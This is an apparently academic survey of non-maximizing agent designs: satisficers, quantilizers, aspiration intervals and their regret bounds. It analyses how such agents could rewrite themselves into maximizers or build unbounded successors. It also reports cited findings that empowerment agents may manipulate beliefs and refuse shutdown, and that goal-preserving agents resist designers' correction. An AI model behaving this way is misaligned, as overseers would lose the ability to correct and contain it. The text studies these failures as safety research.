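At terminal states, $H$ is 0. The quantity $e^{H(s,a)}$ is the number of equally likely futures that would be just as unpredictable. For the apple robot, this number is 1 for staying home, 2 for walking and 3 for public transport, where arriving late, buying three apples and buying six could each have probability 1/3. The criterion thus favors the combination of staying home and walking, which has the lowest variance.

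The disordering potential can still be a poor guide to harm. An action that is certain to cause a disaster leaves a predictable future, while a walk through a large garden may lead to many different harmless states. The result also depends on how finely the model distinguishes states, a weakness shared by arguments about power, as Thorstad's Dreamland shows. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people. Like the quantilizer, it favors staying close to ordinary behavior and needs a trustworthy default.

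An agent that always chose the action with the best safety score would again be a maximizer, and the score might omit something important. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend choosing actions at random, with safer ones more likely:

$$P(a)\propto\exp\Bigl(-\beta\sum_j\alpha_j\,g_j(a)\Bigr).$$

Here $g_j(a)$ is the action's score on criterion $j$, where lower is safer, and $\alpha_j$ is that criterion's weight. With $\beta=0$, all candidates are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the agent approaches strict minimization. The designer can set $\beta$ so that, for example, the safest candidate is nine times as likely as the least safe one. Alternatively, the agent can use one criterion to discard the worst candidates and another to choose among the rest, so that a good score on one can't make up for a terrible score on the other.

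Dima and colleagues argue that randomness adds safety, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is plausible for a single choice, but the risk accumulates over an episode. If each step carries an independent 1 percent chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63 percent. Randomness is useful protection against errors in the safety scores only if dangerous actions are very rare among the candidates or the agent excludes them beforehand.

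### Learning from experience

The project first tried to build aspirations into Q-learning, before it turned to planning with a known model. In the simplest version, the agent chooses actions at each step so that their average value lies a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the lowest action value to the highest. Ordinary Q-learning corresponds to $\lambda=1$. The learned values converge for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, but the return that a given $\lambda$ will produce is hard to predict. In one two-step problem, the agent enters a rewarding state with probability $\lambda$ and can then expect a return of $20\lambda$, so its expected return is $20\lambda^2$. With $\lambda=0.5$, it gets 5 instead of 10, which is half the maximum of 20.

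The project then let the designer directly set a target for the expected return, called the aspiration, and tested two ways of updating it. One subtracts each reward from the aspiration, and the other rescales the aspiration between feasibility intervals that the agent has to learn. The tests used a repeated bandit, a small boat-racing game and an empty grid with an exit. Subtraction gave more stable results, although rescaling has the better theoretical guarantee.

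Rescaling failed because it needs accurate estimates of the returns. Ordinary Q-learning finds the best action as long as it ranks the actions correctly, even if its estimates are far too low. Suppose an agent that rescales aims for a total of 5 over ten rounds, each worth from 0 to 1, but wrongly estimates that the most it can get in total is 5. It places its aspiration at the top of the interval, maximizes in every round and ends up with 10. With subtraction, the agent could respond to getting more than expected by aiming for less in the remaining rounds.

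In the bandit experiments, the agents at first picked the best options whatever their aspiration, and overshot it. Later, they learned to avoid rewards toward the end of an episode, and their average return approached the aspiration. An agent with a moderate aspiration can behave as a maximizer during training because it underestimates the return it can achieve.

A later version learned the upper and lower reference values separately, which also made it possible to change the aspiration without retraining. In the bandit and the boat-racing game, rescaling did about as well as subtraction after a million training steps, but not after 100,000. The method still performed poorly on the empty grid. One untested explanation is that the two reference agents learned about different parts of the grid, since one tended to stay in a corner and the other headed for the exit. Dima and colleagues later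 reported that preliminary experiments with a single measure suggested learning was viable, but their guarantees are for planning with a known model.

### A turn toward human power

Heitzig's more recent work pursues a different objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that promotes people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide variety of goals. The agent maximizes an aggregate measure of this power "softly", choosing better options more often without always choosing the best. From an analysis of typical situations and a learning experiment in a small grid world, the paper concludes that such systems might be safer than those that maximize an ordinary reward.

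This gives up part of SatisfIA's original working assumption that an AI should not maximize any function of the state of the world. Some of the side effects resemble those of ordinary maximizers. The 2025 paper reports that the agent might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed, and increase the inequality of power between people and AI systems. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) repeats these points. Both papers leave open whether the effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase aggregate human power. That defense assumes that the measure of human power is right, and aspirations were meant to make this assumption less critical. The 2025 paper calls for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach and for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments.

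## Self-modification and the building of successors

The definitions so far assume that the agent's decision rule is fixed. An agent that can edit its own program, or write another program to act for it, can also choose the rule. It then judges a plan to install a maximizer by the same standard as its other plans.

Suppose the office program that needs at least 10 paperclips in expectation can download a maximizer and let it take over. The maximizer would divert the factory's deliveries, so downloading it would yield a million paperclips in expectation and easily meet the threshold.

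### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, makes this point in general. For an agent $A$ and a quantity $U$, it compares two expectations:

$$E[U\mid A\text{ maximizes }U]\;\ge\;E[U\mid A\text{ satisfices }U].$$

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected $U$. A satisficer sometimes takes a different one, which can only lower the expectation. If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can therefore also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. This is easier when the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers manage to ban every variant of this self-modification.

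As the post mentions, the inequality can fail in one case, when other agents punish $A$ specifically for being a maximizer. Fear of opposition alone does not make it fail, because a maximizer can also keep its demands modest when that brings the highest expected $U$.

A commenter objected that an agent may have thresholds for several quantities, and that maximizing one could ruin the others. The reply was that a single threshold for the expectation of $\min(U_1-N_1,\,U_2-N_2)$ can replace two thresholds, $N_1$ and $N_2$. This is stricter than the original pair. Suppose both thresholds are 1 and a fair coin decides whether the agent gets 2 of the first good and none of the second, or the reverse. The agent meets both thresholds on average, but the minimum is always −1. The commenter is right that such an agent can't simply become a maximizer of $U_1$, but it can become a maximizer of the smaller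 of the two expected surpluses, because that maximizer meets both thresholds whenever any policy does.

An agent that cannot edit its own code can still build a maximizer, which another commenter saw as the actual problem. A maximizing helper is a simple and effective way to gather resources, and it may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needs.

### Permission and preference

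The inequality shows that the definition permits the rewrite. It does not show that the agent prefers it. If the satisficer already expects to reach its threshold $k$, then

$$k\;\le\;E[U\mid A\text{ satisfices }U]\;\le\;E[U\mid A\text{ maximizes }U],$$

so staying a satisficer and becoming a maximizer are both acceptable, and the definition does not rank them.

In a later post, *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes a satisficer as maximizing $g(E[U])$, where $g$ is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. Since $g$ never decreases, maximizing $E[U]$ also maximizes $g(E[U])$, but a satisficer need not maximize $E[U]$.

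Arbital's *Other-izing*, an article from a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximizer. The article finds the same weakness in "meliorizers", which replace their current policy only with a better one, since becoming a maximizer may well count as an improvement.

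The definition permits a satisficer either to pursue its goal directly or to run a maximizer, so its behavior depends on the rule for choosing among acceptable plans. A program that takes the fastest acceptable plan will download the maximizer if that takes less time than ordering a box of paperclips. One possible safeguard is to let the agent modify itself only when this strictly increases its value. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) finds this condition reasonable for agents that maximize utility, since a change that brings no improvement is wasted effort. Under this condition, a satisficer that already meets its threshold would not modify itself, but one that falls short still could.

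The safeguard also covers only deliberate changes to the agent's own program. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that an agent can add optimization in many other places. A thermostat, for example, forces one part of the world to a set temperature. Within the agent's own reasoning, taking the highest-ranking solution is often just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. An agent can therefore acquire maximizing parts without considering whether to become a maximizer.

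### When the definition requires a rewrite

The comment about Sally was a reply to a reader of Armstrong's 2011 post, who asked why a satisficer would need to rewrite itself if it could act like a maximizer when that was the best way to reach its threshold. Before the toss, Sally can foresee that she will take the smaller prize if she wins, which gives her an expected return of only 8.5. Becoming a maximizer would give her the 9 she needs, so the definition now requires her to change.

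Sally needs a way to bind her later self, because her definition fails the replanning test. She can do this without becoming a maximizer in general. A rule such as "never take the first prize" would work equally well in this game, and with a threshold of 8.8, she could adopt a rule of passing 60 percent of the time. Becoming a maximizer may be the easiest option to program, but it also changes what she does in every other situation.

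An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance and sticks to it has no such need. Some of the commenters had in mind updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have committed to before it learned anything. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove in *Understanding Trust* that an agent following a version of this theory that picks the whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behavior. For every policy $\pi$ that involves self-modification, they define an effective policy $\text{eff}(\pi)$ that produces the same outward behavior without self-modification, so in a fair environment the two policies are equally good.

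Their theorem concerns maximizers, but the reasoning carries over to satisficers. If a self-modifying policy meets a threshold in a fair environment, so does its effective policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)\ge k\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^{\text{eff}(\pi)}(s_0)\ge k.$$

Sally can get the same effect as "become a maximizer, then pass" by passing after a win. This also lets her keep her rule for selecting among acceptable policies, which she would lose by becoming a maximizer.

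The theorem only removes the need to self-modify. A policy that installs a maximizer remains as acceptable as its effective version, so the selection rule still has to exclude it. Demski and colleagues also find the result unsatisfying because it leaves out what makes trust between an agent and its later self difficult. A powerful agent cannot work out its response to every situation in a single computation, so it has to trust later decisions that it cannot yet predict. Demski and colleagues prove further results for agents that choose one action at a time, but only by assuming that the agent's separate choices do not work against each other the way Sally's do.

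Armstrong added a similar warning to his post. A satisficer that chooses whole strategies but has limited computing power may be unsure whether it can calculate the right ones in advance. It might then turn itself into a maximizer as a precaution.

### A repair that rewards ignorance

One commenter proposed that a satisficer should prefer options that are certain to keep it satisfied. Armstrong had tried and failed to define such an agent. He replied that if the agent must never let its expected return fall below the threshold, it will blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reaches the threshold. With no new information, its expectation then stays the same.

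Suppose an agent with a threshold of 9 is 90 percent sure that it has made ten paperclips and otherwise has none. Its expected number is exactly 9. If it counts them, it will find ten with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1. On average its expectation doesn't change:

$$0.9\times10+0.1\times0=9.$$

But one time in ten, the count would lower the expectation to 0, which the rule forbids, so the agent refuses to count. An agent with a capped utility has the opposite problem, since it keeps counting to become more certain.

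The same thing happens whenever the expected return is exactly at the threshold and the news could change it, because news that could raise the expectation could also lower it. An agent whose expected return is well above its threshold can tolerate some news, but must still avoid any that might take it below. A satisficer with remembered thresholds avoids this problem because its threshold can fall after bad news.

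### Targets and quantiles

An agent that maximizes its probability of reaching a target is a maximizer from the start, so the question is whether it keeps its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that choose, together with each ordinary action, the policy or utility function they will use at the next step. They distinguish three ways in which such an agent can evaluate its future:

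| Evaluation | Utility function used for the future | Policy assumed for later actions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Current or future | Favors changing the goal |
| Ignorant | The current one | Current | Indifferent to changes |
| Realistic | The current one | Future | Avoids harmful changes |

In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with a constant 1. A hedonistic program does so and stops trying to win at chess. A realistic program leaves its utility function alone because its future self would win fewer games after the change.

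Suppose a contestant in the game show has a target of 10 and could change it to 8 before the toss. A hedonistic contestant makes the change, because every outcome reaches the new target. An ignorant contestant is indifferent, because they expect to pass after a win regardless of the target. A realistic contestant keeps the target of 10, because with a target of 8 they might settle for the 9, which would reduce their chance of success by the original standard from 1/2 to 0.

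Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. This holds only for situations the agent reaches, so it may adopt a policy that would act badly in situations that never arise.

The guarantee is weak for an agent with a target, because so many actions can be optimal. Once the agent has reached its target and cannot lose anything afterwards, its probability of success is 1 whatever it does. Building a maximizer of some unrelated quantity is then as good as doing nothing, and the theorem does not exclude it. Before the agent is certain of success, it has a reason to build any helper that makes success even slightly more likely. In both cases the agent keeps its limited goal but may build successors that are not limited.

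The theorem also requires that the environment does not react to modifications and that the agent knows their consequences and plans perfectly. It does not cover an agent that tampers with its input, for example by changing the counter that reports its return. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that the incentive to preserve the reward function works only because the agent expects a successor that acts differently to score lower by the current reward function. The paper reports simulations in which an agent fails to preserve its reward function despite this incentive.

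Goal preservation also has a drawback, because a realistic agent resists designers who want to correct a badly chosen target. If it learns from experience, it may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

An agent that requires a success probability of at least $p$ has the same problem as Sally. If it foresees that it will reapply the requirement later and fall short overall, it has to change its rule beforehand.

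An agent that uses quantiles may also have to rewrite itself, but not always into a maximizer of the expected return. In the earlier example with $\tau=0.6$, the agent plans to take a certain 5 if it wins a coin toss, but once it has won, it would gamble on getting 10 instead. Turning itself into a maximizer of the expected return would not prevent this, because the gamble has an expected return of 6. To keep to its plan, the agent would have to commit to a fixed target of 5 or carry its quantile levels forward.

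### The quantilizer's chance of building a maximizer

According to Arbital's article on mild optimization, the key idea of quantilizing is that a quantilizer does not treat turning itself into a maximizer, or building a more powerful optimizer, as just as acceptable as its other options. *Embedded Agency* is less optimistic, finding no special reason for a quantilizer to preserve its algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents.

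Both are right in part. Let $M$ be the event that the agent installs or builds a maximizer. The limit of $1/q$ applies to this event as it does to any other, so a quantilizer that draws a whole policy satisfies

$$P_Q(M)\;\le\;\frac{P_\gamma(M)}{q}.$$

If the people whose behavior defines the base distribution $\gamma$ would build a maximizer once in a million episodes, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ would build one at most once in 10,000 episodes. A threshold alone does not limit how often an agent builds a maximizer.

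But the protection comes entirely from the base distribution. The quantilizer ranks policies by expected utility, and Armstrong's argument implies that policies that build a competent maximizer should rank near the top. If these policies are all in the top $q$ fraction and their total base probability is below $q$, the quantilizer builds a maximizer with probability exactly $P_\gamma(M)/q$, which equals the bound. If their total base probability is $q$ or more and they outrank all other policies, the quantilizer always builds one. This could easily happen if the base distribution describes software engineers, who write optimizing programs as part of their work.

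Building a successor usually takes many steps, and each may look ordinary. Drawing a new action at every step therefore gives much less protection against this, as with the operator who skips five safety checks in a row.

The limit can also weaken over generations. If a quantilizer trains a successor to imitate its choices, and the successor draws from the best fraction $q$ of those, the successor is drawing from the best fraction $q^2$ of the original base distribution. With $q=0.1$, by the third agent an option can be 1,000 times as likely as under the original base distribution. A successor preserves the original limit only if it continues the policy its predecessor drew, or redraws from the same top fraction given what has happened.

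Using a model learned from people as the base distribution creates a further problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies agents that maximize reward while staying close to an imitation of a trusted policy. The imitation has to give unprecedented actions meaningful probability because its training data cannot rule them out, and the agent can then exploit or amplify that probability. The same reasoning applies to the quantilizer bound, although the paper does not study quantilizers. If people would build a maximizer once in a billion episodes but the model assigns this a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ may build one as often as once in 100 episodes. More training data helps only slowly, because the amount of departure from the imitation that is enough for nearly maximal reward grows extremely slowly with the data.

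Even a correct probability does not bound the damage if the damage has no limit. Carey's *When to use quantilization* argues that in fully general, autonomous tasks, an action may have complex effects on the whole future. He thinks it reasonable to assume that hidden costs and hidden benefits are both unlimited in such cases, and under that assumption only plain imitation has a guarantee. Building a successor that keeps acting indefinitely seems to be a clear example of such a case.

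### The doubly bounded satisficer

In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong looked for an agent that would have a reason not to become a maximizer. His doubly bounded satisficer keeps the expectation of $U$ between a lower limit $e_1$ and an upper limit $e_2$, which is the same as the aspiration interval. A maximizer of $U$ would usually exceed the upper limit and a minimizer would usually fall below the lower one, so the agent generally does not turn itself into either.

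In the game show, for example, an interval from 8.6 to 8.8 excludes both.

The agent may still become a maximizer of something else. If nothing is uncertain, every policy leads to a known value of $U$, so the agent can meet its standard by turning itself into a maximizer of a utility that is 1 if $U$ lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. With uncertainty, maximizing this utility may not meet the standard. No single outcome of the game show lies between 8.6 and 8.8, so the maximizer would be indifferent between taking and passing, and its expected return would depend on how it broke the tie.

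Armstrong illustrates the difference with two numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent sees both and chooses one as its $U$. Always choosing the higher number gives an expectation of 2/3, always the lower 1/3, and choosing at random 1/2. If the interval is a narrow band around 2/3, the agent has to act almost like a maximizer. For another narrow band, he proposes a mixed rule: choose the higher number if both are above 1/2, and otherwise choose at random.

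Both numbers are above 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the higher one is then 5/6 on average. Half the time, one number is above 1/2 and the other below, and a random choice gives 1/2 on average. In the remaining quarter, both are below 1/2 and the average is 1/4. The expectation is therefore

$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac56+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{25}{48}.$$

The post gives 19/48 because it uses 1/3 instead of 5/6 in the first term. That value cannot be right because the rule never does worse on average than a random choice, which gives 24/48. The interval for this example should be centered on 25/48.

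The mistake does not affect Armstrong's conclusion that no natural utility function corresponds to the mixed rule. An expected utility maximizer that chooses at random between 0.2 and 0.6 must value them equally. If it also chooses at random between 0.2 and 0.9, it must value 0.6 and 0.9 equally, but the mixed rule always chooses 0.9 over 0.6.

Like a point aspiration, this interval also permits a gamble between the extremes. The agent could turn itself into a maximizer with probability 9/16 and into a minimizer otherwise, since

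$$\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac{7}{16}\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{25}{48}.$$

Armstrong acknowledges this weakness in his follow-up post and concedes in the comments that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer in this respect.

### Rewriting to stay inside the interval

The doubly bounded satisficer can also have a reason to change itself into something other than a maximizer. In the follow-up post, an agent has three actions that set $U$ to 0, 4 or 11, and it needs the expected value of $U$ to be strictly between 4 and 6. Chance will remove one action, leaving the agent to choose between the other two. Before the removal, the agent can plan to choose at random between the remaining actions, which gives an expected value of 5. But if chance removes the action worth 11, the remaining actions give at most 4. If the agent applies the same interval again at that point, it has no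 acceptable option, so it has a reason to commit to the random plan beforehand.

Carrying the aspiration forward makes this unnecessary. At the start, the feasible expectations run from 4/3 to 26/3, with 5 at the midpoint. Rescaling puts the new aspiration at the midpoint of the remaining range, which is 2, 5.5 or 7.5 depending on the action removed. These average 5, and the agent can meet each one by choosing between its two actions with equal probability.

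Without this memory, the agent may also avoid information, like the satisficer that refuses to count. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants its degree of belief in some claim to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, when a video would show whether the claim is true. If its belief is already in that range, it does better by not watching. If its belief is 0.3, it might have an unreliable witness watch the video and describe it vaguely. The description could raise the belief to 0.5 with probability 0.2 and lower it to 0.25 otherwise, which averages 0.3, as it must. An agent that can modify itself beforehand needs neither method, because it can turn itself into one that ignores the information.

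### What an interval demands of successors

Suppose the agent's return includes everything that its successors produce, and its expected return must not exceed $e_2$. If the return can't be negative and a maximizer would produce at least $R$, the agent can build the maximizer with a probability of at most $e_2/R$, since a higher probability would push the expected return above $e_2$. An office program that must keep its expected number of paperclips between 10 and 100 can build a maximizer that yields a million with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. For the household robot with an aspiration of 2.5 apples and a feasible maximum of 6, the maximum probability is 5 in 12. If the return can also be negative, this bound may no longer hold, because a second successor can offset the first by lowering the return.

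However, an agent's return may not include what its successors produce. SatisfIA's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, assumes that an agent becomes inactive at the end of an episode and that nothing more is added to its return. A successor could stay active after that. The robot could bring home the right number of apples and leave behind a machine that keeps stripping the orchard. It could also build a machine that maximizes the number of oranges, which are not counted in the return. Keeping the agent's own return within an interval does not restrict either machine.

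SatisfIA sets this question aside by treating the agent as entirely separate from its environment and requiring designers to hard-code the decision algorithm, although it calls agents that are part of their environment an essential extension for future work. Hard-coding can prevent the agent from rewriting itself, but not from building a successor. Choosing randomly among acceptable policies isn't safe either. SatisfIA warns that unsafe ways to fulfill an aspiration may not be rare enough for random choice to avoid them reliably, which is one of its reasons for adding safety criteria.

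A successor that uses the same algorithm should receive the aspiration that remains at the time of the handover, not the original one. If the robot came by public transport and hands over at the market, its successor needs to aim for 3.75 apples. Two successors need to divide the aspiration between them. If the robot builds two copies of itself and each aims for 2.5 apples, the household gets 5 on average, even though each copy meets its own aspiration exactly.

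A designer can also restrict successors directly. In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong lists properties that people seem to expect of a satisficer, including that it would not effectively help a maximizer of the same quantity and would not effectively resist a minimizer. A commenter replied that an agent with a threshold would use everything it had to stop a minimizer that threatened its ability to meet the threshold. Armstrong agreed that this is the kind of behavior to avoid and said he was following the intuition about satisficers more than the formal definition. His list describes the desired behavior but does not give an algorithm for producing it.

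*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a more formal treatment of a related property, corrigibility, which means accepting correction from one's designers. A corrigible agent is of little value if it replaces itself with a more capable agent that is not corrigible, so the paper penalizes creating agents that are not corrigible or that would create others that are not. One could penalize the creation of immoderate agents in the same way, or use an aspiration set to limit the probability that the agent ever builds a maximizer.

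Either approach requires a list of the actions that create such agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* assumes that this list is known and leaves a full definition to others. As a short-term approximation, it suggests listing actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. A list for maximizers would be harder to write. It would have to include training a network to maximize a score, and whoever wrote it would have to decide whether building the thermostat counts.

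## Repeated failure and the revision of aspirations

Some standards are impossible to meet from the start. The highest feasible expected return in the game show is 9, so a contestant with a threshold of 9.5 has no acceptable policy. Others become impossible during an episode, as when the household robot aims for an average of 3.75 apples at the market but finds only three left. An agent can also miss a feasible standard in episode after episode because of bad luck.

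Agents that maximize a probability or a quantile always have a policy to follow, and so does a quantilizer, because every base distribution has a best fraction. For agents with a threshold, a required probability or an aspiration interval, there may be no acceptable policy. Their definitions only separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, so these agents need a fallback rule for that case. The rule may change the standard, or it may keep the standard and specify how the agent acts while no policy meets it. An agent that keeps an impossible standard easily becomes a maximizer. If the agent instead adjusts its standard to its results, the standard may drift.

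The designer of a quantilizer is similarly tempted to lower $q$ after poor results. Halving $q$ after each of ten failures reduces it from 0.1 to about 0.0001, which raises the limit on expected cost from 10 times to 10,240 times that of the base distribution.

An agent with a target for its actual return may also find during an episode that it can no longer reach the target. In the earlier example, an agent that needs 5 with one step left fails whether it takes the safe 1 or the 0.1 chance of 4. If its fallback is to minimize the expected shortfall, it takes the safe action, which leaves it 4 short, while the risky one leaves it $0.1\times1+0.9\times5=4.6$ short on average. If its fallback is instead to come as close as possible in the best case, it takes the risky action, which could leave it only 1 short.

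An agent that carries forward a feasible threshold or aspiration interval avoids this problem as long as its model is correct. The robot at the half-empty market faces the problem because its model was wrong. If the robot clips its aspiration to the nearest feasible value, it buys all three apples.

### Bad luck or an impossible standard

An agent that knows its environment can compute what is feasible, and a run of bad results gives it no reason to change its standard. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, describe a shopper looking for a cheap television. Prices follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, and each further store costs the shopper 15 in lost time. The shopper's best strategy is to stop at the first price of 789 or less. About one store in seven offers such a price, so 21 percent of shoppers will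 visit ten stores without finding one. They should still hold out for 789, because their failures do not change what they can expect from the eleventh store.

A learner who doesn't know the probabilities may need many failures to learn that a standard is impossible. A contestant who always passes in the game show gets 8 or 10 with equal probability, so the return has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1. After $n$ games, the average return typically differs from 9 by about $1/\sqrt n$. To distinguish a true average of 9 from one of 8.8 with a margin of two standard errors, the contestant needs about 100 games, and to distinguish it from 8.98, about 10,000.

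Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, avoid the question by assuming that at least one option meets the threshold. In their model, an agent that must be certain it has found such an option never stops exploring, whereas one that accepts a small probability of error settles on a set of acceptable options after a finite time.

### Fallbacks in a bandit problem

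Suppose a bandit has two options that pay 0.8 and 0.5 on average, and the learner accepts any option with an average of at least $\sigma$, its satisfaction level. Michel analyzes a simple algorithm that works like policy satisficing. It takes the option with the highest observed average if that average reaches $\sigma$, and otherwise chooses at random. If the best option's true average $\mu^*$ exceeds $\sigma$, the expected total shortfall below $\sigma$ is at most

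$$\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\sigma}\left(\Delta_i+\frac{2}{\Delta_i}+\frac{2\Delta_i}{(\mu^*-\sigma)^2}\right),\qquad \Delta_i=\sigma-\mu_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the true average of option $i$. This limit does not depend on the number of rounds. The shortfall of a standard optimizing method such as UCB1 keeps growing, because UCB1 never entirely stops checking the worse options.

Reverdy and colleagues claimed that a satisficer's shortfall must also keep growing, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Michel traces the mistake to a theorem about learners that have to find all the good options, whereas a satisficer needs to find only one.

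The limit rises steeply as the satisfaction level approaches the best option's average. In the example, it is about 27 for $\sigma=0.65$, 50 for $\sigma=0.7$ and 5,807 for $\sigma=0.79$. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but when the level is close to that average, a few unlucky results can make the only acceptable option look unacceptable.

If $\sigma$ is 0.9, neither option is good enough. Once the observed averages are accurate enough, the algorithm almost always chooses at random, and its average reward is 0.65. A learner with no standard could have settled on the better option and received 0.8.

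The risk-sensitive satisficing (RS) rule in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* handles failure differently. If the agent has tried option $i$ $n_i$ times and received $E_i$ on average, the option's value is

$$RS_i=n_i\,(E_i-\sigma),$$

and the agent takes the option with the highest value. Suppose it has tried one option seven times with an average of 0.4 and another twice with an average of 0.6. With $\sigma=0.7$, the values are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent takes the option it has tried less often, which might still turn out to be satisfactory. With $\sigma=0.3$, the values are 0.7 and 0.6, so it stays with the more familiar option even though the other has a higher average. Policy satisficing would switch to the option with the higher average, so RS is closer to what Simon had in mind.

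The paper proves that if some option's average exceeds $\sigma$, the agent eventually chooses only satisfactory options. It does not analyze what happens if none does, but the formula gives the answer. Each choice of an option changes its value by $\mu_i-\sigma$ on average, so all the values keep falling. The agent always picks the one that has fallen least, which keeps them roughly equal. With averages of 0.8 and 0.5 and $\sigma=0.9$, this means

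$$n_1\,(0.9-0.8)\approx n_2\,(0.9-0.5),$$

so the agent takes the better option four times as often as the other.

A third possibility is to aim for the best that is feasible. An agent with a known model does this by clipping its aspiration to 0.8. Michel's more general algorithm does it by switching to UCB1 once no option can plausibly reach $\sigma$. The fallbacks have these long-run results:

| Fallback when $\sigma=0.9$ | Share of choices for the better option | Average reward |
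|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 50% | 0.65 |
| Take the highest RS value | 80% | 0.74 |
| Clip the aspiration or use UCB1 | Approaches 100% | 0.80 |

Michel's algorithm drops $\sigma$ only when every option's upper confidence bound, which is its observed average plus a margin for uncertainty, lies below $\sigma$. If the observed averages match the true ones, the agent must try the better option about 2,400 times before this happens. This safeguard also weakens the guarantee when $\sigma$ is achievable, because the 2 in the last term of the formula becomes a 7. With $\sigma=0.7$, the limit rises from 50 to 150.

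The fallbacks that earn less are not necessarily safer. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* tests an extension of RS on a data set of 8,124 mushrooms, of which 3,916 are poisonous. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −15 on average, and refusing a mushroom gives 0. The agent's aspiration level is fixed at 4, which neither eating nor refusing a poisonous mushroom meets on average. An agent that applied the original RS formula to poisonous mushrooms alone would eat 4 out of 23, because $4\times(15+4)=19\times(0+4)$. With an aspiration level below 0, it would learn to refuse them all.

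The extended method estimates values from a mushroom's features, so it need not make this mistake as often. Its regret (the total loss compared with always making the best choice) was lower than that of LinUCB and, at first, LinTS, both standard optimizing methods. An agent can therefore do well overall even when it cannot meet its standard almost half the time.

### Learning to meet a satisfaction level in an MDP

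In an MDP, a learner has to find out which states its actions lead to as well as what rewards they bring. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, by Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, considers a process that continues indefinitely and a learner that accepts any policy whose average reward per step is at least $\sigma$. It measures failure by the σ-regret, which adds $\sigma-\rho^\pi$ for each step the learner spends on a policy $\pi$ whose average reward $\rho^\pi$ is below $\sigma$. This uses the policy's true average, so an unlucky run under an acceptable policy does not count as failure.

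Their algorithm SAT-RL works as follows, where $S$ is the number of states:

1. Try every action in every state at least $S+1$ times, and continue if necessary until the estimated model has a route from every state to every other.
2. Compute the policy with the highest average reward in the estimated model.
3. If this average is at least $\sigma$, follow the policy until it has visited all the states to which it keeps returning. Otherwise, try every action in every state about $S$ more times.
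4. Update the model and go back to step 2.

If the best policy's average $\rho^*$ exceeds $\sigma$, the expected σ-regret stays below a constant, however long the process runs. Apart from logarithms and a term that is usually negligible, the constant is of the order

$$\frac{AS^2D^{7/2}}{(\rho^*-\sigma)^2}+\frac{\Delta^+AS^2D_W^3}{(\Delta^-)^2}.$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions, and $\Delta^-$ and $\Delta^+$ are the smallest and largest amounts by which an unacceptable policy falls short. The diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are farthest apart. $D_W$ is the corresponding number for the slowest policy that gets from one state to the other.

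This constant can be enormous. With ten states, four actions, a diameter of 10 and a best policy 0.1 above the satisfaction level, the first term is about 126 million. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner suspect that the problem is easier than their proof suggests. They also show that every algorithm has a σ-regret of at least the order of $AS/\Delta^-$ in some MDPs. With the same numbers of states and actions and a $\Delta^-$ of 0.1, $AS/\Delta^-$ is only 400. The actual difficulty could lie anywhere between these figures.

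If no policy reaches $\sigma$, SAT-RL has no reason to stop exploring. Once its estimates are accurate, it keeps trying every action in every state, including the worst ones. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner therefore propose a second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, which explores with UCRL2, a standard method for finding the best policy. Each exploration phase has a minimum length eight times that of the one before. If $\sigma$ is out of reach, the expected regret compared with the best policy after $T$ steps is at most

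$$1+34DS\sqrt{AT\log(3T^2)}$$

plus a term that does not grow with $T$. The average regret per step approaches 0, so the agent turns into a maximizer. The guarantees for SAT-UCRL depend on where the satisfaction level lies:

| Satisfaction level | Regret compared with $\sigma$ | Regret compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Above the second-best policy but below the best | Constant | Constant |
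| At or below the second-best policy | Constant | May grow in proportion to $T$ |
| Equal to the best policy | May grow in proportion to $T$ | Grows more slowly than $T$ |
| Above the best policy | Grows in proportion to $T$ | Grows more slowly than $T$ |

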